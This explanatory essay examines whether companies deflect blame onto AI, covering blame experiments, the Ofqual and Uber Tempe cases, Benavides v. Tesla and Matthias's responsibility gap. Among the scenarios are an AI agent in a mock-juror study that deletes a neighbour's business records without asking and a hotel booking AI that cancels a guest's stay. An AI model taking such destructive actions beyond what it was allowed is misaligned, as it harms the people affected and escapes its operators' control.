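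When a human delegate got the answer wrong, choosers were treated about as well as if they had failed on their own (8.26 against 7.29, in units worth 10 cents). When an algorithm got it wrong, choosers were treated better than if they had failed on their own (12.96 against 8.53). After good outcomes, delegating to either a human or an algorithm made no significant difference.

This result does not depend on a forced trade-off, because nobody could reward or punish the algorithm. But the effect is small, and calling it lighter punishment is a little misleading, because all four averages were rewards. Choosers who failed through a machine received an extra 44 cents on average. Feier and colleagues also did not report a direct test of whether the algorithm protected choosers more than a human delegate did, and a significant effect for one but not the other is not enough to show a difference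 between them. Choosers showed no clear sign of exploiting the advantage. When the delegate was an algorithm, 56% delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person, a gap that could easily be chance.

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, the researchers gave the algorithm no name, voice or face, to avoid suggesting that it had a mind. If choosers were treated leniently, it was not because anyone had cast the machine as a villain.

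Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, found a similar effect in eight studies of sexist hiring, using scenarios based on a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because it marked down women's applications. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm rated women lower than when a human recruiter did, apparently because they thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice. The same difference appeared among employees of Norwegian technology firms, and it was larger for those who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance of the technology does not seem to explain it.

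The results were less consistent for outrage at the company than for outrage at the discrimination itself. In one study, 458 people rated their outrage at a fictional firm, AeonTech, from 0 to 100. Before they heard of any discrimination, they were more outraged if the firm screened applicants with an algorithm (23.6) than with a human (11.4). Afterwards, the ratings did not differ significantly (64.5 for the algorithm and 60.2 for the human). The discrimination added less outrage when an algorithm caused it, but outrage at AeonTech ended up no lower, because people had disliked its use of an algorithm from the start.

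When participants compared two companies side by side, they judged the one with the sexist algorithm slightly less harshly than the one with the sexist recruiter (54.4 against 59.7 on a scale combining blame, punishment and anger). But the company with the algorithm also got less praise when the hiring process produced unusual gender equality instead (41.9 against 50.8).

The largest effect concerned liability. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that rejected applicants were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination. Agreement that the company was liable averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had rated the women lower, and 67 when a human had. The researchers also told participants that the claim required discriminatory intent, so the result is weaker evidence for the critics than it looks. A participant who thought that software has no prejudices, and who saw no sign that its owners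 had any, was following the instructions by giving the company a lower rating. US law also allows claims over hiring practices that unintentionally disadvantage women, but the researchers did not ask about those.

In a study of 783 people, Bigman and colleagues also found that the leniency disappeared when people learned that the algorithm came from a software firm known for treating women badly. These participants were about as outraged as those who read about a human recruiter (5.83 and 5.85 out of 7). Outrage was lower, at 4.96, when the firm had equal numbers of male and female programmers and equal pay. People appear to judge an algorithm partly by what they know about its makers.

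People may not generally think algorithms are less prejudiced than humans. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies, with 1,252 participants, in which people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. One of the three researchers also led the studies that found the opposite. People's views may depend on the details of the case, or on how many stories about biased algorithms they have come across.

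### Brands, and an algorithm called Charles

In marketing research, Srinivasan and Abi's *When Algorithms Fail* (2021) compared customers' reactions to mistakes by algorithms and by employees. Customers consistently judged the brand less harshly when an algorithm was at fault. In a preliminary study of 403 people, an investment firm that had lost its clients' money scored 4.55 on a seven-point scale of brand attitude if an algorithm had made the error, and 3.63 if a financial manager had. When there was no error, the firm's scores did not differ significantly between the two.

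Some of the measures involved real choices. In one experiment, 157 people read about an electronics retailer whose charity campaign had called Covid-19 "the Chinese virus". They could give part of their $1.50 fee to the World Health Organization through that retailer. They gave an average of 21 cents when told that an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents when told that managers had.

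Srinivasan and Abi's results suggest that a brand does better when people hold the machine less responsible for a failure, which is the reverse of what the blame-shifting argument implies. In an experiment about a recall of Fiat Chrysler cars, 251 participants saw less agency in an algorithm than in the company's employees (3.65 against 4.87) and held it less responsible for the defect (4.53 against 5.11). They also had a slightly better opinion of the brand when the algorithm was at fault (4.59 against 4.17).

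Their next experiment added an algorithm with a human name. The 372 participants read that an investment firm's losses were the fault of a financial manager, a financial algorithm program or "financial algorithm program Charles". They could then donate part of a possible $5 bonus to a food charity through the firm.

| Who made the error | Brand attitude (1–7) | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.25 | $2.05 |
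| Algorithm called Charles | 3.74 | $1.60 |
| Financial manager | 3.63 | $1.57 |

Giving the algorithm a name removed nearly all of the firm's advantage. Describing software as able to learn had a similar effect in an experiment about offensive posts on Twitter. This evidence suggests that a company that wanted to escape blame would do better to present its AI as an ordinary machine. Brooks's *Sorry, Siri*, an article from Srinivasan's university, warns companies that give their programs names and personalities to expect worse reactions when something goes wrong.

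Customers can think a firm is careless and still like its products, so brand attitude is not a measure of blame. It is also unclear how far participants accepted that a machine had made the mistake. In the charity experiment, those who read that an algorithm had designed the advertisement still rated the error's cause as largely human (5.81 out of 7, against 6.29 for those who read about managers). Many of them presumably assumed that someone had written the algorithm or approved the campaign, in which case blaming the algorithm would probably do little to draw their attention away from the people responsible.

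### Why the results point in different directions

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measured blame. Joo found that blame shifted from the company to a human-like AI in the two studies where participants divided a fixed total of blame, but not in the one where they rated each party separately. Results also varied among studies that used separate ratings, because researchers compared different things and asked different questions about the company.

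The right way to test whether hero and villain labels help companies is to compare human-like AI with plain AI. Apart from Joo's results when people had to divide blame into shares, this comparison gives no evidence that the labels help. The company's rating in Joo's second study did not fall, and the investment firm fared worse when its algorithm was called Charles. When Bigman and colleagues described a hiring algorithm as having its own tastes and opinions, people thought it more prejudiced than when it was described as a mathematical tool (59.8 against 46.4 out of 100), but they were no more or less outraged.

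Comparing a machine with an employee addresses a different question, which is whether a company gains by using AI at all. The answer is tentatively yes, at least for customers' attitudes and for accusations of deliberate wrongdoing, probably because people see nobody who meant any harm. The machine isn't a scapegoat in this case, because people judge both it and the company more mildly than they would judge a human and the same company.

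How much people blame the company may depend on whether the AI seems more like an employee or a piece of equipment. People expect an employer to answer for its staff, so they blame the company for the faults of an AI that seems like an employee. If the AI seems more like equipment, its failure looks closer to bad luck. People do blame companies for defective products, but perhaps somewhat less than for prejudiced or careless staff.

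This is a problem for critics who want journalists and companies to call AI a tool. They are right that organisations can receive less blame when they act through machines, but calling AI a tool may not correct this and could make it slightly worse. The result about sexist programmers suggests that reporting what the people behind the system did would work better. Readers learn little about the hotel from "The hotel's AI tool cancelled her stay." They would have more reason to blame the hotel if they learned that the manager had turned off the confirmation step to save time.

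The third premise is poorly supported as a general claim. A few results are consistent with blame shifting from companies to AI systems, but they are small, are close to the threshold of statistical significance, or can be explained in other ways. However, none of these experiments involved a villain as vivid as the "rogue agents" of 2026.

### Organisations that blamed the algorithm

Companies and governments have used the excuse anyway. *Hiding Behind Machines*, an earlier draft of Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), describes how Lufthansa's fares jumped in 2017 after the bankruptcy of Air Berlin, its biggest rival on German domestic routes. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, which it said had responded to rising demand. This did little to calm the public. The competition authority investigated, and its president, Andreas Mundt, said that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".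 The authority decided against formal proceedings in 2018 because fares had come down after easyJet entered the market, not because it accepted Lufthansa's excuse.

In December 2020, Stanford's medical centre had its first Covid-19 vaccines to distribute. Joo recounts that the list of recipients included only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians, but also some administrators and people working from home. At least 100 residents protested. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm. The algorithm was a set of scoring rules that people at the hospital had written. It gave credit for things like age and place of work, so residents scored badly because they tend to be young and to move between departments.

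The protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks", and some held signs reading "We don't trust them". They seem to have blamed both the algorithm and the leadership, rather than making the algorithm a scapegoat. The hospital soon accepted responsibility and promised to revise its plan. Joo sees the case as an example of how officials might use an algorithm to deflect responsibility. It is also an example of how that can fail when the people harmed are colleagues who know who runs the hospital.

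In the best-known British case, the government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a formula to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. The formula relied heavily on each school's past results and lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, which university places depend on. Pupils protested, and within days the government abandoned the formula and went back to the teachers' grades. Later that month, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results.

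Ministers had asked Ofqual to keep the national spread of grades similar to earlier years, and the formula did so. The word "mutant" wrongly suggests that the formula had changed into something its makers never intended. The unfairness to bright pupils at schools with weak records followed from the ministers' aim and from the method officials chose to achieve it.

Johnson's phrase drew a lot of ridicule, but it didn't delay a remedy, because pupils already had their new grades. The head of Ofqual had resigned the day before he spoke, so his remark cannot have caused that resignation. The government also removed the most senior civil servant at the education department, while the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, kept his job for another year. Officials seem to have taken the blame for Williamson more than the algorithm did.

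In all three cases the excuse persuaded few people, but such cases are not a fair sample, since they are famous partly because the excuse was unpopular. If a bank tells a customer that the system rejected her loan and she accepts that explanation, the case never reaches the news.

A company may also have good reasons to play down what its AI did. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe a 2023 lawsuit by families of dead patients against the US health insurer UnitedHealth. The families allege that the company let an algorithm called nH Predict deny care that doctors had approved, knowing that 90% of its denials were wrong and that few patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says it never used nH Predict to decide coverage. Blaming the algorithm would support the families' claim that the company let it make those decisions.

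### Does the excuse work as a public relations strategy?

Research on how organisations respond when something goes wrong offers some evidence beyond famous cases. *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication* (Choi, 2024) compared denials, excuses and apologies after AI failures. According to PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis*, denial worked worst, and excuses and apologies did not differ significantly. Choi thinks acknowledging the problem is what matters.

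This finding is better for companies than the three cases suggest. In this field, an excuse usually admits that something went wrong but plays down the organisation's intentions or its control over events. "Our system behaved in a way we did not expect" fits that description. If an excuse protects a company's reputation about as well as an apology does, the company has little reason to choose the apology, which is more likely to commit it to putting things right. However, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two work equally well.

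Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures, including the companies' statements and the media coverage. Several traditional responses were effective and others tended to fail. They also identified a newer strategy, in which companies take advantage of uncertainty about who is accountable for AI. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, explain that this "mirroring" strategy blames the public for misusing the technology. A company might say, for example, that malicious users tricked its chatbot into misbehaving. This differs from the scapegoating that worries critics of "rogue AI" stories, in which the company blames the AI.

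In one experiment, 586 Americans read a news story about a fictional airline with a faulty chatbot. Depending on the version, the story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developers or the customers. The airline then blamed its customers, with or without expressing sympathy for them. When it expressed sympathy, its reputation averaged about 4.3 out of 7, regardless of whom the story had blamed. Without sympathy, it averaged 4.0 if the story had also blamed customers and 3.5 if it had blamed someone else.

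Jimenez Barreto and colleagues conclude that mirroring combined with sympathy can substantially reduce the damage to a company's reputation. But the airline blamed its customers in every version. The experiment therefore shows that it is better to blame customers with sympathy than without it. It does not show whether the airline would have done better to apologise, blame the chatbot or present itself as a victim too.

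## Blame that lands on operators, users and victims

A company can escape blame by pointing to a person instead of casting the AI as the villain. The hotel's manager could tell the guest that her message was unclear, or that the receptionist on duty should have noticed the cancellation. The booking system would then look fine, and so would the decision to use it. If companies usually escape blame this way, the third premise of the blame-shifting argument is wrong about where the blame goes, although the critics could still be right that companies avoid accountability.

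### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this pattern a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she studied well-known accidents with automated systems and their media coverage, and described how people can assign responsibility to someone who had little control over what the system did. Her cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France Airbus in 2009.

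A car's crumple zone folds up in a collision to protect the people inside. EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, explains that in Elish's version the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but US regulations make the pilots legally responsible for its operation, and courts have consistently upheld this.

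A company can benefit from blaming either an AI system or the person operating it, but blaming the system requires admitting that it failed. Blaming the operator lets managers keep saying that the system works, which helps anyone who wants to continue using or selling it.

Describing an AI system as an agent might protect its operators. If a newspaper reports that the booking system went rogue, readers have less reason to be angry with the receptionist. The Munich participants held a driver less responsible for a crash when an AI warning system had been active. A critic who persuades reporters to stop blaming the AI can't be sure the blame will go to the company.

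### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, assigned to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found serious failures by the driver and Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Fortune (2018) reported that the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed it to recognise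 and react to jaywalkers.

The software determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that the car needed to brake hard. The car could not do so because Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour. Uber relied on the safety driver to step in, but had not designed the system to alert her. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

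The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing factors at Uber, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers, and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the decision by Herzberg, the victim, to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

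The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on Uber. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reported that he called the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by "an organization that unfortunately did not make safety the top priority".

Only the safety driver faced criminal consequences. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber in 2019, and the following year a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

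The Tempe crash, often treated as a textbook moral crumple zone, fits the term only in part. The driver's only job was to watch the road, and she was looking at her phone. She could probably have prevented the crash if she had been watching, so she had more control than Elish's definition suggests. But Uber had given one person a dull task that people are known to do badly, and had turned off the automatic braking that might have made up for her lapse. She deserved some blame, but the criminal penalties still look lopsided.

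The imbalance between the driver and Uber may have more to do with criminal law than with how people judge machines. It is much easier to prosecute a driver for looking at her phone than a company for a poor safety culture. Despite the driver's guilt, investigators also examined Uber in detail and told it to set up a proper safety management system. Neither the prosecution nor the investigation required anyone to see the car as a moral agent.

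### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Experiments can show whether ordinary people are also harder on the human in an automated car. Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to judge crashes in which a car had killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control of the car. One drove, and the other was supposed to step in if the driver made a mistake.

Cosmos' *Blaming the driver in a 'driverless' car* reports on a study of crashes in which a human and a machine shared the driving. When only one of them had erred, participants blamed that one. When both had erred, participants blamed the human much more, whether the human had made the original mistake or had failed to correct the machine's. The researchers thought the public might react too weakly to crashes of this kind.

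Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve the technology "and thus car manufacturers". He suggests that governments may need to regulate the safety of these cars directly, because lawsuits could let manufacturers off too lightly.

Delft University of Technology's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports an experiment in which participants blamed drivers most for crashes of partly automated cars, even though they recognised that the automation had made drivers less able to avoid them. This is better evidence of Elish's moral crumple zone than the Tempe case, because the experiment also asked what the driver could have done.

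In an apparently opposite result, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers across a range of situations. Participants were also less forgiving of either kind of driver for a mistake in a simple situation than for one in a new or complex situation.

The two findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues compared machine drivers with human drivers, while Awad's double-error cases put a human and a machine in the same car, so participants could choose which to blame. People may well expect more of a machine than of a person but still blame a person who could have prevented the crash. If so, having a human at the wheel gives a manufacturer some protection from blame, which it will lose once its cars have no driver.

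### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Miami jury had to judge a crash much like Awad's double-error cases. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. This driver-assistance system can steer and control speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

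Autopilot detected the stop sign and the parked SUV, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary for law students. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also criticised the name "Autopilot", which many people have long said exaggerates what the system can do.

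In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, and Tesla had to pay its share, about $42.6 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so he did not have to pay the other $86.4 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which brought its total to about $243 million.

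The jury gave the human twice as much blame as the company whose system also failed, as one would expect from Awad's results. But the verdict does not fit well with Rahwan's worry that courts would let manufacturers off. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concludes that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver "may not hold water with juries". The strategy still partly worked, since McGee's 67% share of the fault cut the compensatory damages Tesla owed by two-thirds, but the punitive damages were larger than that reduction.

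Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone was to blame. She refused in a decision made public in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending before a federal appeals court.

Business groups supporting Tesla rely heavily on the driver's conduct. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that McGee, the driver, overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. This is a serious argument about causation. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group, uses the jury's finding that the driver was 67% at fault to argue against punitive damages, saying courts should not punish a manufacturer when someone else bears most of the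 fault. If the court agrees, the driver's share of the fault will have reduced Tesla's damages twice.

The victims were also in an unusually strong position because they were bystanders. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, as Marquette University Law School points out. In most US states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing from Tesla. Users who are also victims therefore stand to lose the most when blame falls on users.

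### Mock jurors and an AI system that cannot be at fault

The law does not let jurors assign blame to an AI system, so real verdicts cannot show how much they would have assigned it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, therefore asked 199 Americans, recruited online, to act as jurors, first with the AI system on the list of possible wrongdoers and then without it.

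The participants first learned that an action counts as legally relevant fault if it shows a lack of reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and the harm was foreseeable. A surgeon who does not wash his hands and whose patient then dies of an infection meets all three conditions. Participants then judged two of the following four cases. In each case, the victim lost $100,000.

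| Case | What happened | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan clones an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses a recording to get a ransom from her husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition follows an AI system's diet and a friend's advice to fast, and ends up in hospital | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |
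| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deletes his neighbour's business records | 37.1% |

Participants in the experiment first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law turns fault into money and divided the fault once more. The same company had developed and deployed the AI in every case, so the experiment could not show how people divide blame between a developer and a separate deployer.

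Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one. They faulted it much more often in the two cases where its maker had contributed to the harm. In the kidnapping case, nobody could tell whether the scammer had used the AI recording or one made with ordinary software, and in the weight-loss case, the fasting did the damage. This suggests that people blame an AI system partly for what it did, and not just because it is a machine.

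Some participants came close to scapegoating. One gave the AI system in the data-loss case 65% of the fault because it had deleted important records "without checking with anyone first", and thought its maker deserved no separate blame. The survey had told participants that the maker could easily have built the system to ask before deleting files. Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if its deployer allowed it to.

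People who saw more mind in AI were hardly more likely to blame it. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the fault participants gave the AI system correlated at 0.12 with how much agency they saw in the AI systems they use every day, and at 0.11 with how much capacity for experience they saw in them. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Joo found stronger correlations, but asked about the AI in the story. Nguyen and colleagues asked about whichever systems participants happened to use, and two-thirds of participants gave those systems zero on both questions about feeling, which left little variation to correlate with blame. The result is evidence against the idea that a general habit of humanising AI leads people to blame it, but we can infer less from it about how participants saw the AI in the cases they were judging.

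### Where the AI's share of the blame went

Participants had given the AI system some fault in 97 of their usable answers. When they could no longer blame it, they had to decide who should get its share. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where some of that share goes to the user or the victim instead of the deployer.

Three participants each assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor who used the AI and 15% to the AI system. Once the AI was removed from the list, they divided the fault differently.

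| Participant | Author (victim) | Deployer | Editor (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% |

P167 gave all 15 of the AI's points to the deployer, so no blame leaked. P099 gave seven to the deployer, six to the editor and two to the author, so eight points leaked compared with P167's answer. Nguyen and colleagues call this amount absolute leakage, and it equals the rise in the victim's share plus the rise in the user's.

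P099 still blamed the deployer slightly more than the editor, however, and in the same ratio as before. Without the AI's share, the other three shares added up to 85%, and multiplying each by 100/85 brings the total back to 100%. The results are 11.8%, 47.1% and 41.2%, which round to P099's answer. Proportional leakage counts only the blame that the victim and user gain beyond this rescaling, so for P099 it is zero.

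P033 blamed the deployer less than before, even though the only new information was that the AI system could not be at fault. The author gained 15 points of blame and the editor 10, an absolute leakage of 25 points. The author's share was still 13.2 points higher than expected under proportional rescaling, and the editor's was 3.8 points higher, a total of about 17.

Blame leaked in absolute terms in 71 of the 97 answers (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. After proportional rescaling, it leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The researchers left out two answers that had given the AI all the fault, because there was nothing to rescale. They also ignored changes of up to one point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger.

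Which figure matters more depends on who should answer for the AI system. If a deployer should answer for its AI as an employer does for an employee, the deployer should get the AI's whole share, and 73% is the figure to use. If the AI is more like a wrongdoer who has gone bankrupt, proportional rescaling is fairer, because American courts usually divide a missing party's share that way. A California court did this in 1983, turning shares of 10% and 40% into 20% and 80%. The 27% is safer evidence that people turned against users and victims, because the 73% includes many participants like P099, who kept the same balance between the humans and the company.

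Even the 27% may be somewhat too high. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI system still on the list, so some participants may have changed their answers because they reconsidered the case. They are unlikely to have simply forgotten their earlier answers, since the survey reminded them. The experiment also had no version with ordinary software in place of AI, so it cannot show that AI causes more of this leakage than other faulty software would. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors tend to be suspicious of injured people in general, though they also hold companies to higher standards than individuals.

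The result suggests that insisting AI is only a tool is not enough to direct blame to its creators. Participants in the second phase learned that the AI system could not be at fault, which is roughly what critics of "rogue AI" want readers to understand. Some responded as those critics would hope, including one who wrote that if a machine cannot be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". But many others shifted part of the AI's share of the blame to the person who had been using it or the person it had harmed. Calling AI a tool invites people to ask who was using it, which may lead them to blame the user.

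### What a reassignment costs the victim

In much of the US, courts reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault, a rule called comparative negligence. Under P167's answer, the author was 10% at fault and could recover $90,000 of his $100,000 loss. Under P033's, he was 25% at fault and could recover $75,000. The $15,000 difference comes entirely from how a juror handled the fault of a machine that cannot pay.

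The author could lose much more if the editor has no money, because many states make each defendant pay only its own share. The deployer would owe $55,000 under P167's division or $30,000 under P033's, and the author would get nothing else.

The hotel's guest could do even worse because she is both the user and the victim. If a juror divided the fault for her €600 loss as P033 did, and gave her both the author's share and the editor's, she would be 70% at fault and could recover €180. With P167's division, she would be 45% at fault and could recover €330. In a state that bars claims by anyone at least half at fault, she could recover nothing under P033's division but still €330 under P167's.

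Cut-offs like this might tempt jurors to adjust their findings so that the victim gets paid. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in the third phase with four rules:

- Contributory negligence gives the victim nothing if the victim is at fault at all.
- A 50% bar gives the victim nothing from half of the fault upwards.
- Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full compensation from any defendant who is at fault, even by 1%.
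- A modified version of joint and several liability applies only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

About two-thirds of the participants learned one of these four rules, and the rest learned only rules without cut-offs. All of them saw a calculator that turned their percentages into dollars as they typed. Participants who had learned one of the four rules changed their findings enough to cross a cut-off in only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%), and the others did so in 3 of 131 (2.3%). No single rule had a significant effect, but together the four made a result that favoured the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely, which was only just significant.

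Those who crossed a cut-off tended to explain it with new arguments about the facts and never mentioned the money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51% and justified this by assuming that the deployer had promised to keep the manuscript safe, which was not in the case. Another reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before.

Some evidence suggests that real juries respond more strongly. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so would bar the claim. That study compared different states, so other explanations are possible. In the experiment, many participants had started too far from a cut-off for a small change to matter. For contributory negligence, only 23% of the relevant answers were in the range where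 the researchers thought the rule might influence people.

All these results come from individuals who read a paragraph about each case on a screen, without deliberating or hearing from lawyers. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree. Deliberation might correct an unusual answer such as P033's. Lawyers could sway participants either way, because the victim's lawyers would argue that the AI is the company's product and the company's lawyers would blame the user, as Tesla's did.

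### Making one defendant pay for all

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when at least two parties have carelessly deployed or used a generative AI system and caused a single harm. The author could then collect his full $75,000 under P033's division from the deployer alone, even though it was only 30% at fault. The deployer would bear the risk that the editor could not pay. Under this rule, the plaintiffs in *Benavides* could have sought all $129 million of their losses from Tesla, less any credit for McGee's settlement.

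There are precedents. Nevada and Oregon normally make each careless defendant pay only its own share, but make exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover software, let victims recover in full from any one of several liable companies.

One objection is that a company with 1% of the fault could end up paying for nearly everything. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this could burden small AI companies and slow innovation, but think stronger incentives for safety are worth it. They also argue that jurors would be unlikely to invent a small amount of fault to make a rich deployer pay, since few participants in the experiment crossed a cut-off. The experiment is a weak test of this because participants were not told who could afford to pay. Real jurors would probably know that an AI company has more money than a restaurant owner.

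The proposal would protect victims when blame leaks to a user who cannot pay. It would not restore compensation that a victim loses by being found partly at fault, so it would make no difference in the 23 answers where blame leaked only to the victim. It would not help the hotel's guest either, since any blame that leaked to the user would fall on her.

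## Responsibility gaps and the defence that the AI acted on its own

When people blame a machine, its maker may still have to pay a refund, a fine or a court judgment. According to the fourth premise of the blame-shifting argument, companies at least sometimes escape these consequences. Wasserziehr worries that this is becoming easier, because some public figures have begun to talk as though AI itself were responsible for what it produces.

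A company can blame the AI itself, or it can say that nobody is to blame because nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. No defendant seems to have won a case with the first defence. The second is harder to dismiss because a serious philosophical argument supports it.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made that argument in 2004. He had worked as a programmer before he turned to philosophy, and he was writing about machines that learn from experience. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

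1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has control. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, so the operator answers for using it. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer answers for the defect.
3. A machine that learns can change its own rules while it works, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or control everything it does.
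4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.
5. People will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that society faces a growing "responsibility gap", a set of harms for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility.

He illustrates the ordinary case with a candle. If someone burns down the house while using a candle properly, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

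Matthias's main example of a learning machine is a lift in an office tower that adapts to the movements of the people who work there. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. More careful programming could not have prevented the mistake either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for that wait.

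Today's AI agents fit this description only in part. Developers usually fix a language model's internal settings before releasing it, so the hotel's booking system would probably not change its own settings between guests. But these agents do have other features that Matthias relied on. Nobody can simply read what a neural network has learned, its behaviour depends on what it encounters in use, and an agent often acts where its developer is not watching.

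### Is there really nobody to blame?

Matthias seems to demand too much foresight for responsibility. He argues that even if a manufacturer knows how often its lifts perform well, that statistic does not rule out errors and so does not settle who is responsible. But people often deserve blame for harms they could predict only in general. A restaurant that undercooks its chicken does not know which customer will fall ill. Similarly, the hotel could not have predicted that its system would misread this guest's message, but it could have predicted that a system allowed to cancel stays without asking would sometimes cancel the wrong one. The hotel also chose whether to use the system and what to let it do.

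Matthias partly anticipates this objection in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning of their dangers. He calls this a different point, and adds that a safe alternative may not exist. But this kind of responsibility is usually the main point for accountability. People would blame the hotel's manager for letting software cancel the trip unchecked, and hardly anyone would blame him as if he had cancelled it himself.

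Some gaps may remain. A developer could test a system thoroughly, restrict its access and warn its customers, and the system could still cause a kind of harm no expert had considered. In that case, perhaps nobody is to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the cost.

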